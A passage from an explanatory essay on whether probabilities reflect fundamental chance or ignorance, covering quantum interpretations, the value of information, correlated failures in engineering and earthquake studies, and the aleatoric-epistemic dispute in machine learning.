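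Σ pᵢrᵢ.

If the person will skip the reference measurement, the Born rule gives instead

Σ (3pᵢ − 1/2)rᵢ.

Suppose the qubit is in the first of the four states, for which the result 0 is certain. Then the pᵢ are 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6, and the rᵢ are 1, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3. The first formula gives 2/3 and the second gives 1. If the reference measurement only revealed an existing fact without disturbing the qubit, skipping it should make no difference. QBists treat the second formula as a rule that goes beyond ordinary consistency but that nature gives us reason to follow.

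Critics object that QBism describes too little of the world outside the person. Wallace asks what makes a piece of laboratory equipment measure an atom's position, if quantum theory does not describe the atom's actual position. A classical description of the laboratory cannot always answer this, because engineers use quantum theory to design lasers and other equipment. Some QBists reply that the world is real and responds to what people do, but that quantum theory guides people's expectations and does not describe the world. This reply is consistent, but it does not explain why one set of expectations works so well for everyone.

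### Copenhagen views and Barandes's proposal

The *Copenhagen interpretation* is a family of views that goes back to Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg. McKeever and Nazir distinguish an older version from a newer one. In the older version, ψ is a tool for predicting observations, and physicists must describe measuring devices in classical terms. Heisenberg placed a movable "cut" between the quantum system and the classical device. The newer version accepts that atoms and electrons exist, takes the textbook rules largely at face value and gives no mechanism for collapse.

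Both versions treat results as objectively random, with no hidden variables that determine them, and both take the Born rule as a postulate. They resemble GRW in this respect, but have no law for when collapse happens. Critics therefore object that an important part of the theory depends on the undefined word "measurement". Defenders often reply that physicists know in practice when a measurement has taken place and that their predictions are extremely accurate. This reply justifies using the theory but does not solve the measurement problem.

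Jacob Barandes has proposed since 2023 that quantum theory is a theory of an unusual stochastic process. In his account, a system always has a definite configuration, such as an arrangement of particles, that changes by chance, and ψ is only a convenient way to calculate. The laws give the probabilities of later configurations from certain starting times, but generally not from the times in between, so Barandes calls the process *indivisible*.

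For example, suppose a qubit starts in configuration 0. Halfway through a certain process, the probabilities of 0 and 1 are both 1/2, and at the end the configuration is certainly 1. In an ordinary stochastic process where the second half worked like the first, each halfway configuration would lead to 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the final probability of 1 would be 1/2. In quantum theory, interference between amplitudes explains the difference. Barandes explains it by denying that the laws supply separate probabilities for the second half. A device that records the configuration halfway through creates a new starting time, and the final probability of 1 is then 1/2.

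Chance is fundamental in this account, and the Born rule connects the stochastic laws with the mathematics of ψ. An obvious objection is that the laws don't specify, even probabilistically, how the configuration gets from the beginning to the end. Barandes can reply that this is a feature of the laws and not missing information. The proposal avoids both many worlds and a physical wave, but this gap is a substantial drawback.

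### The answers compared

| Interpretation | What the probabilities are about | Fundamental or epistemic? | Does ψ describe something real? | Source of the Born rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | Results of measurements | Fundamental | Not directly | Postulate |
| GRW | Where and when collapse happens | Fundamental | Yes | Part of the collapse law |
| Bohm | Unknown particle positions | Epistemic | Usually yes | Typical or evolved starting distribution |
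| Many worlds | An observer's own result or branch | Neither fits easily | Yes | Proof from rationality or symmetry, or postulate |
| QBism | A person's future experiences | Neither: personal credence, no λ | No | Rule for consistent credences |
| Barandes | Changes of configuration | Fundamental | No | Follows from stochastic laws |

Physicists disagree about which interpretation is correct. In 2025 *Nature* contacted more than 15,000 researchers for a survey, and more than 1,100 replied. About 36% favoured a Copenhagen view, 17% an approach based on information or knowledge, 15% many worlds, 7% Bohm's theory and 4% spontaneous collapse. Only about a quarter of respondents thought their favoured interpretation was correct, and others considered it merely adequate or useful. Because most of the researchers contacted did not reply, those with strong interests in the subject may be overrepresented.

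An earlier poll, at a 2011 conference on quantum foundations, included a more direct question about chance. The 33 participants could choose more than one statement about randomness. 64% of them agreed that randomness is a fundamental concept in nature, and none chose hidden determinism. Nobody at the meeting favoured Bohm's theory, which suggests the group was not representative. Copenhagen's popularity is also weak evidence that chance is fundamental, because many physicists learn the textbook rules first and never need to choose between theories that make the same predictions.

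## Deciding when the distinction changes what to do

Someone deciding whether to accept a single bet can ignore the disagreement over what probabilities mean. Suppose a ticket costs $50 and pays $100 if a certain event happens. If the event has a probability of 0.5, the expected profit is zero, whether the event is a covered coin showing heads or an atom decaying within the hour. *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a National Academies review of methods for assessing earthquake hazards, similarly says that a rational person should be equally willing to bet on a coin just before the flip and just after it, as long as the result stays hidden. Someone offering a bet on a coin that has already landed may have looked at it, but that is a reason to change the probability itself.

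The source of the uncertainty can matter when people can learn more before deciding, when they face the same uncertainty many times, or when they rely on backups.

### When information is worth its cost

The *value of information* is how much better a person expects to do by learning something before deciding. Someone who could peek at the covered coin would buy the ticket only if the coin showed heads. They would gain $50 half the time, so the peek is worth $25.

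Suppose the ticket pays if the atom in the sealed box decays within an hour, and the label gives the probability as either 0.2 or 0.8. At 0.8 the ticket has an expected profit of $30, and at 0.2 the buyer should refuse it, so reading the label is worth half of $30, or $15. Knowing in advance whether the atom would decay would be worth $25, as with the coin, but nobody can provide that information if decay is fundamentally chancy.

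No investigation of this bet can be worth more than $25, because the most the buyer can learn from it is the outcome. If every useful investigation would cost more than that, the buyer can treat the 0.5 as chance without finding out whether it is. Similarly, an engineer designing a bridge treats the time of the next large earthquake as random. The time may depend on stresses deep in the Earth's crust, but nobody could map them in enough detail at an acceptable cost.

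This decision depends on cost, so it can change if instruments get cheaper or if one piece of information can inform many decisions. If the buyer could buy 100 tickets on separate atoms of the isotope named on the label, reading the label would be worth $1,500.

More data help only if they carry information about what is unknown. Young (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* with an example that we can picture as two machines and a hidden switch. The switch is equally likely to be set to 0 or 1. The first machine prints random digits unrelated to the switch, and the second prints the switch's setting. After a million digits from the first machine, the probability that the second will print 1 is still exactly 1/2. A single digit from the second machine reveals the setting. If only one digit in 1,000 came from the second machine, a sample of 100 digits would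 include none from it about 90% of the time.

### A hundred tosses

One coin is fair, and another has a probability of heads that is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. A single toss of either coin has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads, and 100 tosses of either give 50 heads on average. But the number of heads varies much more with the second coin.

The *law of total variance* shows how much. If H is the number of heads, then

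Var(H) = E[Var(H | θ)] + Var(E[H | θ]),

where E means the average. The first term is the variance that would remain if we knew θ. For 100 independent tosses it is 100θ(1 − θ), which is 21 for either value. The second term is the variance that comes from not knowing θ. The expected number of heads is 30 or 70, each 20 away from the overall average of 50, so this term is 20², or 400. The total is 421, and the standard deviation is about 20.5. For the fair coin, the variance is 100 × 0.25 = 25 and the standard deviation is 5.

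For n tosses of the uncertain coin, chance contributes 0.21n to the variance in the number of heads, and ignorance of the bias contributes 0.04n². Ignorance therefore accounts for 0.04 of the total variance of 0.25, or 16%, in a single toss, but 95% in 100 tosses. As the tosses continue, the fair coin's frequency of heads approaches 1/2, while the uncertain coin's approaches 0.3 or 0.7.

This matters to anyone who pools risks. Suppose an insurer must pay a large claim if more than 65 of the 100 tosses land heads. The probability of paying is about 0.1% for the fair coin and about 42% for the uncertain one. Insurers can rely on independent losses to average out, but an error in the rate they assume affects every policy in the same direction.

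Repetition also gives people a chance to learn. Tosses of the uncertain coin are exchangeable but not independent, so early results help predict later ones. After seven heads in ten tosses, a bias of 0.7 is about 30 times as probable as 0.3, and the probability of heads on the next toss is about 0.69. A gambler who can choose when to start betting can therefore benefit from watching the uncertain coin first, which would be no help with a coin known to be fair.

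### Two pumps with the same defect

A power station has two backup pumps, and each has a 1% probability of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail is 1 in 10,000. But suppose the 1% reflects uncertainty about whether the pumps share a design defect that would make both fail. Then the probability that both fail is 1 in 100. Adding a third pump of the same design would reduce the probability of losing every pump to 1 in a million in the first case, but leave it at 1 in 100 in the second.

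Intermediate cases are common. Let p be the failure rate of this type of pump. If the pumps fail independently once p is given, the probability that both fail is the average of p², which equals the square of the average of p plus the variance of p. Suppose p is 0.5% with probability 0.9 and 5.5% with probability 0.1. The average is still 1%, but both pumps fail in about one in 3,100 emergencies, more than three times as often as they would if p were exactly 1%.

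Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, warn engineers that uncertainty about a common cause makes events depend on one another, and that a modeller who treats it as separate random variation in each part can miss the dependence. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, point out that engineers estimate the statistics of wind loads from historical data, so even their description of random wind contains epistemic uncertainty. If the record is too short, the shared error may make every building designed from it too weak.

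However, the danger comes from sharing a cause, and not every epistemic uncertainty is shared. Each pump might have its own unknown flaw, unrelated to the other's. The failures would then be independent, even though better inspection could have predicted them. A single chance event, such as a lightning strike, could also disable both pumps. The modeller therefore has to write down which unknowns the parts have in common, because labelling the 1% "epistemic" or "aleatory" does not show this.

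The right remedy also depends on the cause. Testing one pump thoroughly could reveal a shared defect, and buying the second from another manufacturer could avoid it. Extra pumps of the same kind protect well only against independent failures.

### The modeller's choice in earthquake studies

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory otherwise. Two engineers can therefore classify the same coin toss differently without disagreeing about physics. The λ test would give both engineers the same answer, but they could not carry it out, and its result would not identify what either of them should measure.

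The choice has clear consequences in earthquake studies. A *hazard curve* gives the annual probability that shaking at a site will exceed each level. In the 1990s the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, a group of American experts, recommended that analysts keep aleatory and epistemic uncertainty apart. Analysts who do this calculate a separate curve for each plausible model. Each curve includes the aleatory uncertainty, and the spread among the curves represents the epistemic uncertainty. Analysts can then report the mean curve, the median or some other percentile.

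Suppose one analyst models damaging earthquakes near a site as random events with an annual probability of 1 in 1,000. Another thinks there is a 10% probability that a hidden fault exists, which would cause damage with an annual probability of 1 in 100, and that otherwise there is no danger. The mean annual probability of damage is 1 in 1,000 in both cases, but the median is 1 in 1,000 for the first analyst and zero for the second. A rule based on the median would therefore require protection only in the first case.

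The National Academies review objected to the committee's approach because a more detailed model of faults moves uncertainty from the aleatory part to the epistemic part. This changes the median and the other percentiles but hardly affects the mean. The committee had called the division "somewhat arbitrary". The review recommended basing decisions on the mean if it is likely to stay the same over the life of the project.

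If the mean might change, a decision should allow for that. In the example, a survey could find the hidden fault after the owner has built on the site, raising the estimated annual probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Strengthening a finished building can be very expensive, whereas learning that the site is safe would save the owner little, so it may be worth building more strongly at the start. The allowance should depend on how much people are likely to learn during the project, which can be much less than the total epistemic uncertainty.

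Engineers can also check whether the labels affect their conclusions. In a nuclear-safety study, PNNL, a US national laboratory, examined whether the findings would hold if analysts classified the same uncertainties differently. This check is sensible because an arbitrary label should not determine a safety decision.

Some specialists still want different methods for the two kinds of uncertainty. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) argues that methods designed for randomness may represent incomplete knowledge badly. This can happen with the pumps if an analyst reduces everything to one failure rate, but ordinary probability handles them correctly once the model includes the shared defect. Probability cannot help with a cause that nobody has thought of, such as a flood that disables both pumps when the analysis covers only mechanical defects. *The frame problem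 in quantitative practice* (2026) puts such cases in a third category, in which the model's own categories may not fit the problem.

### The dispute in machine learning

Researchers who build predictive models have adopted the terms "epistemic" and "aleatory", usually writing the second as "aleatoric". When a model's prediction of whether a scan shows a tumour is uncertain, collecting more training examples can help if the model was trained on too few, but not if the scan is too blurred for anyone to tell.

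A common method divides the Shannon entropy of a prediction into two parts:

H(outcome) = average H(outcome | θ) + I(outcome; θ).

The first part, which researchers call aleatoric, is the average entropy that would remain if we knew θ. The second, which they call epistemic, is the *mutual information*, the average amount by which learning θ would reduce the entropy. For one toss of the coin with a bias of 0.3 or 0.7, the total is 0.693, of which 0.611 is aleatoric and 0.082 epistemic. The epistemic share is 12%, whereas the law of total variance gives 16%. Both figures are correct, because the first is a share of entropy and the second is a share of variance.

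Other disagreements are more serious. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, describe a learner that has ruled out every value of θ except 0 and 1, like someone who knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement among the remaining possibilities, it is as large as it can be. If it means the number of possibilities left, it is close to its minimum. In their tests of twelve methods, the estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty rose and fell almost together, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. This is strong evidence that the methods fail to separate the two kinds of uncertainty in practice, but weaker evidence that no separation exists.

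Another problem arises when none of the available models fits. If someone fits a straight line to a curved relationship, some error will remain however many points they collect. Trying a curve could reduce it, so whether the error is reducible depends on which models they are willing to consider. *Why machine learning models fail to fully capture epistemic uncertainty* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) argues that common methods neglect this source of error and so miss part of the epistemic uncertainty.

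Young shows that two standard views of what counts as epistemic uncertainty contradict each other. In the hidden-switch example, all the uncertainty about the second machine is epistemic when measured by mutual information. Yet many researchers define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data would remove, and more data from the first machine would remove none of it. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can reduce and a part that only data from a different source can reduce.

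Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, conclude that the division makes sense only relative to a model and its data. The uncertainty about a fair die's outcome is all aleatoric for someone who records nothing about the throw, but none of it would be for someone who could measure every relevant physical quantity. They define aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of the outcome given the recorded features. This is like the λ test with the recorded features in place of the complete state, so recording another feature can change the answer.

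In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) propose starting from the decision. They measure uncertainty by the loss a person expects from the best available action, and ask how much new data is expected to reduce it. If the loss is the squared error of a numerical prediction, this measure is the variance. If the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the person gave to the actual outcome, the measure is the entropy. The expected reduction is a form of the value of information, and it varies from one decision to another.

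Sale and colleagues, quoted in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026), defend the old division and attribute its alleged failures to "flaws of particular mathematical frameworks". Alamri and colleagues derive many of the competing measures from the choice of a model and a loss. This explains why the measures differ, but it does not make any of them the correct one. The critics have the stronger case about the measures in use, but their case does not bear on whether an atom's decay is fundamentally chancy, because the complete state λ does not depend on anyone's data set.

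### Could everyday odds be quantum?

So far we have treated the probabilities for coins and dice as epistemic, because classical mechanics fixes the result after the launch. But coins are made of atoms, and collisions can magnify tiny uncertainties. In *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, Albrecht and Phillips (2012) argue that every successful practical use of probability originates in quantum fluctuations.

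They consider balls of mass m and radius r that move at speed v and travel a distance l between collisions. Quantum theory does not allow a ball to have both an exact sideways position and an exact sideways momentum. The more precise its position is now, the more its path spreads before the next collision. With the best compromise between the two, the uncertainty in where one ball strikes another is

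Δb = 2√(ħl/(mv)).

Each collision then multiplies the uncertainty by about 1 + 2l/r, because a small change in the point of contact changes the direction in which the ball leaves. Once the uncertainty is as large as r, it is unclear which ball will be hit next. The number of collisions this takes is

n = ln(r/Δb) / ln(1 + 2l/r).

A billiard ball with a radius of 2.9 centimetres and a mass of 160 grams, moving at 1 metre per second and travelling a metre between collisions, has a Δb of 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres, far smaller than an atomic nucleus. But each collision multiplies Δb by 70, so after eight collisions it is about as large as the ball's radius.

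| System | Δb as a multiple of the radius | Growth per collision | Collisions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen molecules in air | 18 | 4,250 | Fewer than 1 |
| Water molecules | 0.4 | 4.6 | Fewer than 1 |
| Billiard balls | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 70 | 8 |
| Bumper cars | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 5 | 25 |

This is good evidence that quantum uncertainty can quickly affect visible objects, but it doesn't show that this is the main reason people cannot predict them. Someone who knew the billiard balls' paths to within a thousandth of a millimetre would be unable to predict them after about three collisions. Better measurements would still help up to the eighth collision, so the practical limit is ordinary ignorance.

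Albrecht and Phillips base their analysis of a coin toss on the nerves that control the hand, whose signals vary in timing by about a millisecond. They attribute this variation to the jostling of molecules in water, and therefore to quantum fluctuations. They calculate that it changes the coin's total rotation by about half a turn, enough to make the result unpredictable. But they assume a coin one centimetre across that leaves the hand 5 metres per second faster than the hand is moving, which by their formula makes it spin about 640 times per second. At the 20 turns per second that George used for an ordinary toss, the same variation in timing changes the rotation by only about 0.014 of a turn. Variation in how hard people flip the coin could supply the rest, but the estimate does not include it. Albrecht and Phillips acknowledge that they have probably neglected significant factors and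 call the calculation a plausibility argument.

Some people can control how a coin lands, so the noise in human nerves does not always randomise a toss. When it does, we still cannot tell from the even odds where the noise came from, because any smooth enough spread of vigorous launches gives a probability close to 1/2. And if Bohm's theory is correct, quantum probabilities express ignorance, so a coin toss would not be fundamentally chancy even if its odds could be traced back to them.

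Albrecht and Phillips say that a single useful probability in a system isolated from quantum fluctuations would refute their claim. The physicist Sean Carroll suggested a bet on the millionth digit of π as a counterexample. The digit is fixed, but someone who hasn't looked it up can reasonably give each possible value a probability of 1/10. Albrecht and Phillips reply that the fairness of such bets depends on how people choose the digits. Someone who knew π could choose only positions where the digit is 1, so they argue that the randomness must come from the choice of position, which they trace to the chooser's nervous system or to something like a roulette wheel.

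The reply explains why a long series of such bets would be fair, but it doesn't explain the probability of 1/10 for a single digit that somebody has already named. Albrecht and Phillips can exclude that case because they limit their claim to randomness in physical systems and set aside probabilities that express a scientist's state of mind. But the claim then doesn't cover every practical use of probability, because people also have to make decisions about fixed facts they don't know, such as whether two pumps share a defect.

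The limit matters most in cosmology, where some theories describe a *multiverse* containing many copies of the same observer. The quantum state does not give the probability of being one copy rather than another, and Albrecht and Phillips argue that success with coins and dice does not justify adding such probabilities to these theories. *It's all in your head* (2026) takes the opposite view in discussing fine-tuning, the apparent suitability of the constants of nature for life. It treats every probability as a rational degree of belief, even when the uncertainty comes from chance, so a cosmologist can assign one without a random process behind it. That makes the assignment a legitimate expression of ignorance, but it gives no reason to expect the stable frequencies that make the odds for coins reliable.
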